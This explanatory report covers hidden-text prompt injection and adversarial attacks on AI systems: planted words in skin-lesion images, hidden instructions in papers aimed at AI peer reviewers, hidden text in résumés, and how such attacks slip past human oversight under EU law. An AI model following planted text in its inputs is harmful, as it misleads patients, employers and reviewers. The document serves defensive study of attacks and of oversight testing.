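Hidden text can also mislead models that interpret images. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026, in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They added one word naming the wrong diagnosis, "benign" for a melanoma and "malign" for a harmless mole. They put the word in small letters in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (data that image viewers do not normally display), or in both places.

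Accuracy fell from 58–62 per cent to 0–2 per cent. The word worked as well in the metadata as in the picture, so someone looking at the photograph might see no sign of it. The models may have treated the added word, which was not a command, as a label from a clinic. In a genuine file, such a label would usually be worth taking into account.

The rest of the output did not reveal the manipulation. The models also estimated the patient's age and sex, the lesion's size and position, and other details, and their average accuracy on these hardly changed, from 45.9 to 44.3 per cent. Their stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. When asked three times, they repeated the same wrong diagnosis in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, whereas without the added word they had contradicted themselves on 15 to 25 per cent of the images. A cautious user who took consistency as a sign of reliability would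 have trusted the manipulated answers more.

Güler and colleagues describe their test as a worst case because the attacker must know the true diagnosis to plant the opposite one. That limitation matters less if the attacker always wants the same answer. For example, a dishonest clinic that sells mole removals would always want "malignant".

No doctor took part in the study. A dermatologist examining the lesion would not depend on the model, but patients use the same chatbots and usually cannot judge a mole themselves. The models also performed poorly without an attack, with Gemini 3.1 Pro missing 22 of the 26 melanomas.

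### How many referees pass on what the model writes

The tests of AI reviewers measure the flip rate, s, but a hidden instruction affects a referee's report only if the referee gives the paper to a model and adopts its output. If u is the share of reports for which a referee consults a model, the chance that an instruction alters a given report is

u × s(1 − qc)

If u is 0.16, s is 0.8, and referees who use a model check its assessment half the time and correct it in 80 per cent of those checks, the chance is about 8 per cent. It rises to 13 per cent if they never check.

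Estimates of AI use at machine-learning conferences make a value near 0.16 plausible. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites a finding that referees wrote at least 15.8 per cent of reviews for ICLR 2024 with some help from AI. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21 per cent of reviews at a 2025 conference were likely AI-generated. But some of these referees may only have asked a model to polish their English, and a model that never read the paper could not have followed an instruction hidden in it.

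The referees who use AI may also be those least likely to check its work. Lin cites evidence that AI-assisted reviews tend to arrive close to the deadline, from referees who report less confidence and engage less with authors' replies. If so, a calculation based on the average referee's check rate would understate the risk.

Some organisers now use AI reviews openly. Since its 2026 edition, the AI conference AAAI has given every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones, so any instruction hidden in a paper reaches a model that could follow it. AAAI limits the possible damage by omitting scores from the AI review and leaving the decision to people.

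#### ICML's hidden phrases

Conferences have produced the most direct evidence of whether referees adopt a model's text. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers of ICML 2026 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) report dividing referees into two groups. One could use language models to understand papers and polish reviews, and the other had agreed not to use them at all.

The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper that any model writing a review should include two phrases. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a referee would almost never use the right pair by chance. They checked every match by hand, and estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review across the conference at 0.0001.

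ICML's organizers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 referees who had promised not to use AI. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these referees, about 2 per cent of all submissions. ICML requires many authors to review other papers. The rejections would also have affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference, but the organisers took action only against the group that had promised to avoid AI. If that group wrote half the reviews, the rate within it would be about 2 per cent. The true rate of copying was probably higher, because models did not follow some of the instructions, referees could edit the phrases out, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers say the method may catch only the most careless referees, who paste a model's answer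 straight into the form.

In these 795 reviews, referees submitted a model's wording, including two phrases chosen at random. This is close to a measure of deference, but some of these referees may have read the paper and agreed with the model's assessment. The organisers make no claim about the quality of the reviews. Still, an author's hidden request for praise could probably have influenced many of these reports in the same way.

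#### Objections to the conferences' method

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers for its 2026 meeting. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports several complaints. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, said a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review.

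Auer converts some PDF files to Word documents, which made the hidden text visible in one paper. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, but withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. A referee who saw only one such paper might never have realised the mistake. NeurIPS says it replies to referees who notice the prompts and tells them not to penalise the papers.

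Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. A person might easily write the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS, such as "The claims of the paper". A match would therefore be a much weaker sign of AI use than a match with ICML's random pairs, unless NeurIPS relies on a combination of phrases or other evidence. The committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective, and The Transmitter doesn't report how many referees were caught.

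Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of referees who paste in AI reviews. NeurIPS (2026) tells its reviewers about an experiment on how they use language models and how this affects their reviews. The experiment's results could show more directly how often referees change their judgement because of a model.

### Hidden text in job applications

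Job applicants hide text for similar reasons. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company. Their main detector first looks for text that a person could not see, such as tiny letters or letters the same colour as the background. A language model then classifies the hidden text as either an attempt to manipulate screening or a harmless leftover from a template. hireEZ took part in the research and has added the detectors to its products.

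The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent. In more than 90 per cent of these, the hidden text was extra material, such as a list of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than an instruction. Commands such as "Hire Me" appeared in about 9.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in one dataset and 4.3 per cent in the other, or roughly 140 résumés in total, one in 1,400 of all those scanned.

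*PhantomLint* reports a different pattern. It found numerous CVs in which the hidden text was almost always an instruction to the model to recommend the candidate. However, it was looking for prompts, so it was likely to find commands rather than lists of skills.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1 per cent figure a lower bound because the detector may have missed some hidden text. But the detector also flags harmless files, and from a manual check they estimated that 86 per cent of the flagged résumés were genuine cases. They inspected another 100 résumés that both of their detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden, though that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. The true total could therefore be somewhat below 1 per cent or well above it.

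The paper's abstract states that hidden text has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but this does not match the longer of its two datasets. In that dataset, hidden text appeared in 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of résumés between 2019 and 2023. The share rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell back to 0.67 per cent by late 2025. The number of such résumés can grow even if the share does not, because employers receive more applications. In the early cases, applicants hid keywords before employers commonly used language models, presumably to influence older software that searched for matching words.

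Hidden keywords may work better than hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then compare these with the job's requirements. An instruction may get lost in that process, while a hidden skill is compared directly with the requirements. Ordinary prompt-injection detectors are of little use because a hidden list of skills looks like any other list once software has extracted it. Of the three detectors the researchers tried, two found no more than 7 per cent of the manipulated résumés, and the third flagged nearly every résumé.

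The data do not show whether a recruiter ever opened the files or whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test live screening systems.

A recruiter who read the résumé would have a good chance of noticing a problem, since the visible text would not mention the skills that had raised the applicant's ranking. But this would not undo all the harm. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads the 20 résumés that the software ranks highest. An applicant with hidden keywords moves up to 15th place and pushes an honest applicant from 20th to 21st. The recruiter may read the 15th résumé carefully and reject it, but will never see the honest applicant's.

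## What laws on human oversight require

In the European Union, software that ranks job applicants is subject to the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting tools among the "high-risk" uses, along with credit scoring and remote biometric identification. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses it, called the deployer, must choose those people.

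### One article for the person, another for the machine

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
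- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Lawmakers therefore knew that reviewers defer, but making reviewers aware of this tendency does only a little to correct it. The physicians who scored worse when given deliberately wrong ChatGPT suggestions had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Watching for anomalies also helps little if the attack leaves none on the screen. A chest X-ray classifier that an attacker has fooled displays "no finding" just as it would for a healthy lung.

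Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the article's fourth paragraph concerns errors and faults, and its fifth concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs. The fifth paragraph names data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It calls for "technical solutions" to these AI-specific weaknesses.

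Article 14 thus relies on human oversight without mentioning attackers, and Article 15 requires the system itself to withstand them. In the notation of the earlier sections, a provider can reduce the flip rate s under Article 15, and a deployer can train staff to raise the check rate q and catch rate c. Neither article requires anyone to estimate s(1 − qc), the probability that an attack gets past both the system and the person overseeing it.

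Article 15 also covers some attacks more clearly than others. An invisible perturbation is plainly an input designed to cause a mistake. A scan with a forged tumour is a less clear case, because the model may describe the scan accurately. A vendor that disguises a biased model with misleading explanations is not an unauthorised third party, so a regulator would have to rely on other duties, such as those on transparency.

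### Whether anyone has to test the reviewer

A lawyer could argue that the Act already requires such tests. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, and an attack that defeats the technical defences is such a risk. Its first paragraph requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and effectiveness is hard to show without measuring it. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale.

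Article 9 of the EU AI Act concerns tests of the AI system, and Article 14 requires only that the provider enable the reviewer to do certain things. Article 14 covers intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines in terms of how people can be expected to use a system, so it does not clearly cover a deliberate attack by an outsider. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles expressly requires anyone to test how many engineered errors a reviewer catches.

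The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from a street camera in a police database. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If officers catch 60 per cent of false matches on average and their misses are unrelated, two officers let through 16 per cent. But if half of the false matches are obvious to everyone, and the other half are lookalikes that each officer catches only 20 per cent of the time, two officers let through 32 per cent. An attacker who used only lookalikes would get past both officers 64 per cent of the time.

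EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule also doesn't cover a passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity, which is where an attacker would use a face morph.

### A later start and unfinished standards

The duties in Articles 14 and 15 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

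| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, credit, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review and the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, give the same new dates. The first of these dates had not changed again by 29 November 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

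The same regulation weakened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that literacy. Lawmakers said the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small firms. This change makes the competence requirement in Article 26 more important, because a reviewer can hardly "remain aware" of automation bias without training.

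In practice, whether anyone tests reviewers will probably depend on the standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to comply. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) noted in May that drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open to comment, while most others were still in preparation. A draft on human oversight followed in August. The German standards body DIN lists it as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a comment period that ended on 7 October. DIN says the draft sets out requirements and guidance mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

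Oversight and cybersecurity therefore have separate drafts, just as they have separate articles. Unless one of the drafts covers engineered errors that reach a reviewer, a provider could follow both without ever testing for such errors. Outsiders also have a limited view of the drafting. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

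The Commission published draft guidelines in May on which systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for.

### Data protection and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but under most of them a person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

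An organisation can avoid the rule by adding a person to the process, so regulators had to define what that person must do. In guidelines last revised in 2018, the European data-protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have considered how much people actually influence a decision, not just their formal role in it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final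 choice. Similarly, under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

These tests concern whether a reviewer really takes part, which is closer to q than to c. A passport officer who has full authority and studies every document can pass them and still accept a well-made morphed photo.

Override rates are ambiguous evidence of meaningful review. If an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a careful reviewer corrects 80 per cent of its errors, the reviewer overrides it in 1.6 per cent of cases. A reviewer who overrules 5 per cent of its answers at random looks more independent but corrects almost none of its errors.

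Article 22 also depends on the affected person to complain. A refused borrower may complain, but a fraudster whose engineered application was approved has no reason to.

### Cars that watch the driver

Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to them directly. These rules do require some monitoring of the human reviewer, in this case the driver. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has needed a system that warns drivers who look away from the road for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or about 6 seconds at lower speeds. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers assistance systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision, also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not.

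This is a continuous check on q that no radiologist or recruiter faces. But a driver could look away for up to 3.5 seconds without exceeding the limit, and a car at 100 km/h covers 97 metres in that time. The road patch that Sato and colleagues simulated took the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds, so the driver could miss the whole attack.

Watching the road may not be enough either. In the simulator study by Paula and colleagues, the drivers who let the car cross into the oncoming lane had nothing to distract them, so an eye-tracking camera would probably have rated most of them attentive.

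UN Regulation No. 155 covers attacks by requiring manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of example threats includes false satellite-navigation messages. Vehicle rules therefore have the same division as the AI Act, with one set for the driver's attention and another for the car's security.

### Medical devices and the clinician's independent judgement

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier is still regulated as a device.

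Congress based the exemption on how the maker intends clinicians to use the software, but in the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians often followed the AI even when they had the evidence in front of them. An attacker who altered only the explanation would also undermine the clinician's review, because clinicians often use the explanation to judge the basis for a recommendation.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance on users and security for the devices it regulates. In its 2016 usability guidance, it asks manufacturers to observe at least 15 people from each main user group doing critical tasks. In its cybersecurity guidance, it asks for threat models and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists attacks that use inputs crafted to deceive a model.

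The usability test comes closer to testing the reviewer than anything in the AI Act does. A manufacturer could combine it with security testing by giving some of the 15 users a device whose output the security team had altered. The FDA does not ask for this in its guidance. Fifteen users are also too few to measure precisely how often reviewers notice wrong outputs. If 12 of 15 clinicians notice a wrong output, the true share could plausibly be between about 52 and 96 per cent.

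### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to the algorithm or overrule it for bad reasons. In his view, the policies still make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or contested algorithms, because a human safeguard appears to be in place, and they let vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff.

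Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before the algorithm went into use.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants followed advice from a discriminatory AI as readily as advice from one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Nobody had attacked the AI, but the participants would have been no more likely to resist one that an attacker had deliberately biased. The decisions were simulated, and the experiment does not show how overseers will behave once the AI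 Act's duties apply.

Defenders of oversight have three replies, and an attacker weakens each of them differently.

One reason to require human oversight is that it makes someone accountable. A named official who approved a decision can be asked to explain it, which is impossible with a model. But it makes little sense to hold an official responsible for an error that an attacker engineered and the official had no realistic chance of noticing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The record of who approved what still helps investigators reconstruct an attack.

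Oversight also lets people contest decisions. This is a stronger defense because the person affected often has evidence that the attacker did not control. A patient wrongly diagnosed from a forged scan, for example, can ask for a new scan. The defense fails when the victim never learns of the decision, as when an honest applicant is left off a shortlist because others hid keywords in their applications.

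Human review can still be defended on the grounds that reviewers catch ordinary errors, but this is little evidence that they will catch errors engineered by an attacker. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases without any attack, and reviewers correct half of them. Preventing those 1,000 mistakes may well justify the reviewers' salaries. If an attacker then adds 20 engineered errors and reviewers catch a tenth of them, 18 get through.

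These replies give good reasons to keep reviewers, but they don't address Green's complaint that agencies justify adopting systems by relying on a safeguard nobody has measured. Practitioners interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that oversight is not a catch-all and depends on the reviewer's AI literacy, training and authority.

### Testing the reviewer as a security control

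Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether staff know they tend to over-trust AI and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure how often they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

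A checklist takes little effort, but oversight can pass it without working. Observation gives real evidence but requires expertise in human behaviour, and the results may not carry over to another workplace or a later version of the AI. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by moving to observation when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Their test would look for wrong outputs in general, and they do not discuss errors caused by an attacker.

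Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that organisations evaluate human review as a security control that can fail. They expect human confirmation to be stronger when the reviewer has independent evidence, can see where information came from, understands the uncertainty, and has the time and authority to disagree, and weaker when the AI's output is the main basis for the decision.

Their procedure has six steps, which a hospital could apply to a chest X-ray aid as follows:

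1. Define the objective, for example that no urgent finding leaves the department unreported.
2. Map how the AI affects it, including the order of the queue as well as the answer on the screen.
3. List the points an attacker could reach, such as the image archive or the software that relays the answer.
4. Decide in advance what counts as failure, such as a signed report that omits a visible collapsed lung.
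5. Run the same cases with and without the attack, and repeat them enough times to estimate a rate.
6. Report the attacker's assumed access, the success rate, the effect on the radiologist's judgement and the possible remedies.

The comparison in step five separates mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway from those the attack caused. The hospital should record both whether each radiologist opened the image and whether the report was right, because a low q and a low c have different remedies.

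Allahbakhsh and colleagues also explain that if an attack fools the classifier but radiologists correct every case, the system is susceptible but the attack has not succeeded. They add that if no attack succeeds, the hospital has learned only that those particular attack scenarios failed.

A realistic test would be slow because altered cases would have to be rare. If testers alter one case in 100 and a radiologist reads 50 cases a day, collecting 60 altered cases from that radiologist takes 120 working days. Ten radiologists could do it in 12 days, but the result would be the department's catch rate, not any one reader's. Even with 60 cases, a measured catch rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Testers would also have to correct every altered case before anyone treated a patient based on it.

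Allahbakhsh and colleagues do not report a trial of their procedure, and they list testing human-AI decision loops as an open research problem. They are unsure how to measure manipulation of a person's attention or trust, or how to keep oversight effective when the AI controls which evidence the reviewer sees. For now, a regulator that wanted to require such a test would have no established protocol to cite.

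## Trials of ways to strengthen human review

An organisation can lower an attack's chance of success, s(1 − qc), by making the AI harder to fool, getting reviewers to check more often, or making each check more likely to find the error. Most measures work against only some kinds of manipulation.

| Measure | Rate it mainly changes | Invisible perturbation | Falsified evidence | Manipulated message |
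|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the AI on altered inputs | s | Yes | No | No |
| Software that detects altered inputs | s | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Recording one's own judgement first | q | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random audits | q | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pauses and counter-arguments | q | Yes | No | Partly |
| A second source of evidence | c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital signatures | s | Changes after signing | Changes after signing | If they cover the AI's output |
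| Seeded tests | q and c | Known attacks | Known attacks | Known attacks |

### Making the AI harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on altered images with the correct labels. They can also train separate software to reject altered images before the classifier analyses them. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tried both on cancer scans, altering the scans with a repeated version of the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on unaltered scans, then on a set in which half the scans were altered.

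| Scans | Unaltered, no defence | Half altered, no defence | Adversarial training | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 75.4% | 50.6% | 75.8% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.4% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 50.0% | 87.9% | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Both defences recovered much of the lost accuracy, but neither was better on all three types of scan. In a test with a closely related attack, the detector correctly classified all CT scans and mammograms and 90 per cent of MRI scans. If it did equally well on the attack in the table, the MRI figures imply that it wrongly rejected about one genuine scan in five. A hospital where almost every scan is genuine could not work with that many false alarms.

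The detectors were weaker on very small alterations, though these also fool the classifier less often. The researchers made all the altered images with three related methods, none designed to escape detection. An attacker with a copy of the detector could search for changes that fool both it and the classifier, so the detectors would probably do worse against an attacker who adapts. Ngan and Grother reported a similar weakness in morph detectors that examine a single photograph, which do worse on morphs made with unfamiliar tools.

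### Getting reviewers to check more often

Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the AI's answer makes them look at the evidence. But in the mammography trial by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they read the image first as when they saw the advice first.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found that much depends on how far people trust the AI at that moment. Doctors diagnosed invented patients, and members of the public answered school science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They learned the correct answer each time and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

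When doctors disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26 per cent of the time if their trust in the AI was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. Recording a first judgement therefore does not make people keep it, but it does show when they change it. A hospital could send every case where a doctor switched to the AI's answer to a colleague who has seen neither answer.

The researchers then had the AI interrupt people when their trust was above 8 and give one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 per cent and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. These figures cover only high-trust cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI. Showing the counter-arguments every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI it left high-trust users worse off than showing none. A forced ten-second pause before the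 final answer also reduced over-reliance in the science task.

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 38 per cent in inappropriate reliance, comes from a different intervention. When trust was below 5, the AI gave extra reasons for its answer, which made people less likely to reject good advice. This could help against an attacker who wants people to abandon a good aid, but it could also make an error the attacker has induced more convincing.

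Unlike pauses, counter-arguments come from the AI, so an attacker who can rewrite its explanation can also remove them. In one experiment, the program generated ten answers with a language model and used an argument for the minority answer, if there was one, as the counter-argument. In the skin-lesion test by Güler and colleagues, manipulated models almost always repeated the same wrong diagnosis, so a successful attack may leave no minority answer.

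An organisation would also have to know when trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people about their trust after every problem, and their programs for inferring trust from behaviour were poor at detecting when it was high or low. Reviewers at work also rarely learn the correct answer straight away.

Random audits do not require measuring trust, because chance decides which cases someone checks. The inspection game, a game-theory model, supports using them, but it cannot show how well people search when almost every audit finds nothing.

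### Making a check more likely to succeed

Checking more often hardly helps against falsified evidence unless the reviewer has another source to compare it with. At airports, a screener who suspects a threat in an X-ray image sends the bag for a hand search or a test for traces of explosives, neither of which depends on the image. A second person looking at the same image is a weaker check, because both people may miss the same thing.

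Even with a trusted source, a reviewer may face a difficult comparison. In tests by Godage and colleagues, people detected morphs only slightly more accurately when they had a trusted photograph for comparison. A source that gives a clear answer, such as a bank confirming an account balance, should help more.

Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed a file since a trusted device signed it. A medical scanner computes a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. The viewing software recomputes the code and uses the scanner's public key to check it against the signed one. If an attacker alters the image on its way to the archive, whether by changing a few pixels or forging a tumour, the codes no longer match.

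A signature cannot show that the original was free of deception. A patient who sends someone else to be scanned gets a validly signed image of the wrong person, and an author can sign a manuscript that contains a hidden instruction. Routine software that compresses or crops an image would break the signature. If this happened often, staff might start ignoring invalid-signature warnings, as the crew of the *Marco Polo* acknowledged its alarms without acting on them.

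Training people to recognise altered inputs helped little in Zhou and colleagues' trial with forged mammograms and in Kramer and colleagues' tests with face morphs.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Engineered errors may be much rarer than 1 per cent.

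Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on working radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session.

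| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so those seven were not too faint to see. The settings differed in the share of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

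Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. With H as the share of targets reported and F as the share of target-free cases wrongly reported,

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of case apart, and the threshold measures how much evidence they need before they report a target. By this calculation, the radiologists' sensitivity was 1.79 in the study session and 1.37 in ordinary work, and their threshold rose from −0.28 to 0.16. They needed more evidence to report a cancer and also seem to have been less able to recognise one.

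In most experiments only the threshold changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the threshold but no significant change in sensitivity. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy.

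If rarity mostly raises reviewers' threshold for flagging a case, lowering it again will produce more false alarms as well as more catches. Feedback can also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every case whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

Researchers have struggled to remove people's tendency to miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven remedies, including searching in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Making reviewers pause may therefore help them weigh the AI's advice but not help them find a rare error in an image. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*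 reports that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but rarity still had the stronger effect.

### Artificial threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports show them artificial ones, a practice called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1 to 4 per cent of the bags a screener sees. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the scan again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Under European Union rules, screeners who find too few artificial threats must have more training.

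Screeners' scores on artificial threats seem to reflect how well they find real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. An earlier study found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

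Each screener needed to see about 100 artificial threats to get a reasonably consistent score, provided the images were hard enough. At this airport, 2.9 per cent of bags contained one, so a screener had to inspect roughly 3,450 bags to see 100.

Some of the artificial threats are easy to spot because they look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one image in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Without these flaws, screeners would miss an estimated 12.8 per cent of the threats instead of 11.7 per cent, so the flaws inflate their scores only slightly.

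The artificial threats may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10 per cent of ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without more false alarms.

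In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every added display contained the same letter, they improved at finding that letter but not the other one. In a third experiment, most of the added displays contained one letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling that letter but did not examine more shapes, which may explain the earlier result.

### From airports to hospitals, banks and journals

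The letter experiments suggest that seeded tests, meaning planted cases with known answers, mainly help people find the kinds of target that are planted. If a hospital planted only scans with inserted tumours, its radiologists might get better at finding those but not at noticing that a tumour had been removed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list human confirmation among the fixes that a security test might lead to. Seeded cases could show whether that fix works, but only for attacks the testers have thought of.

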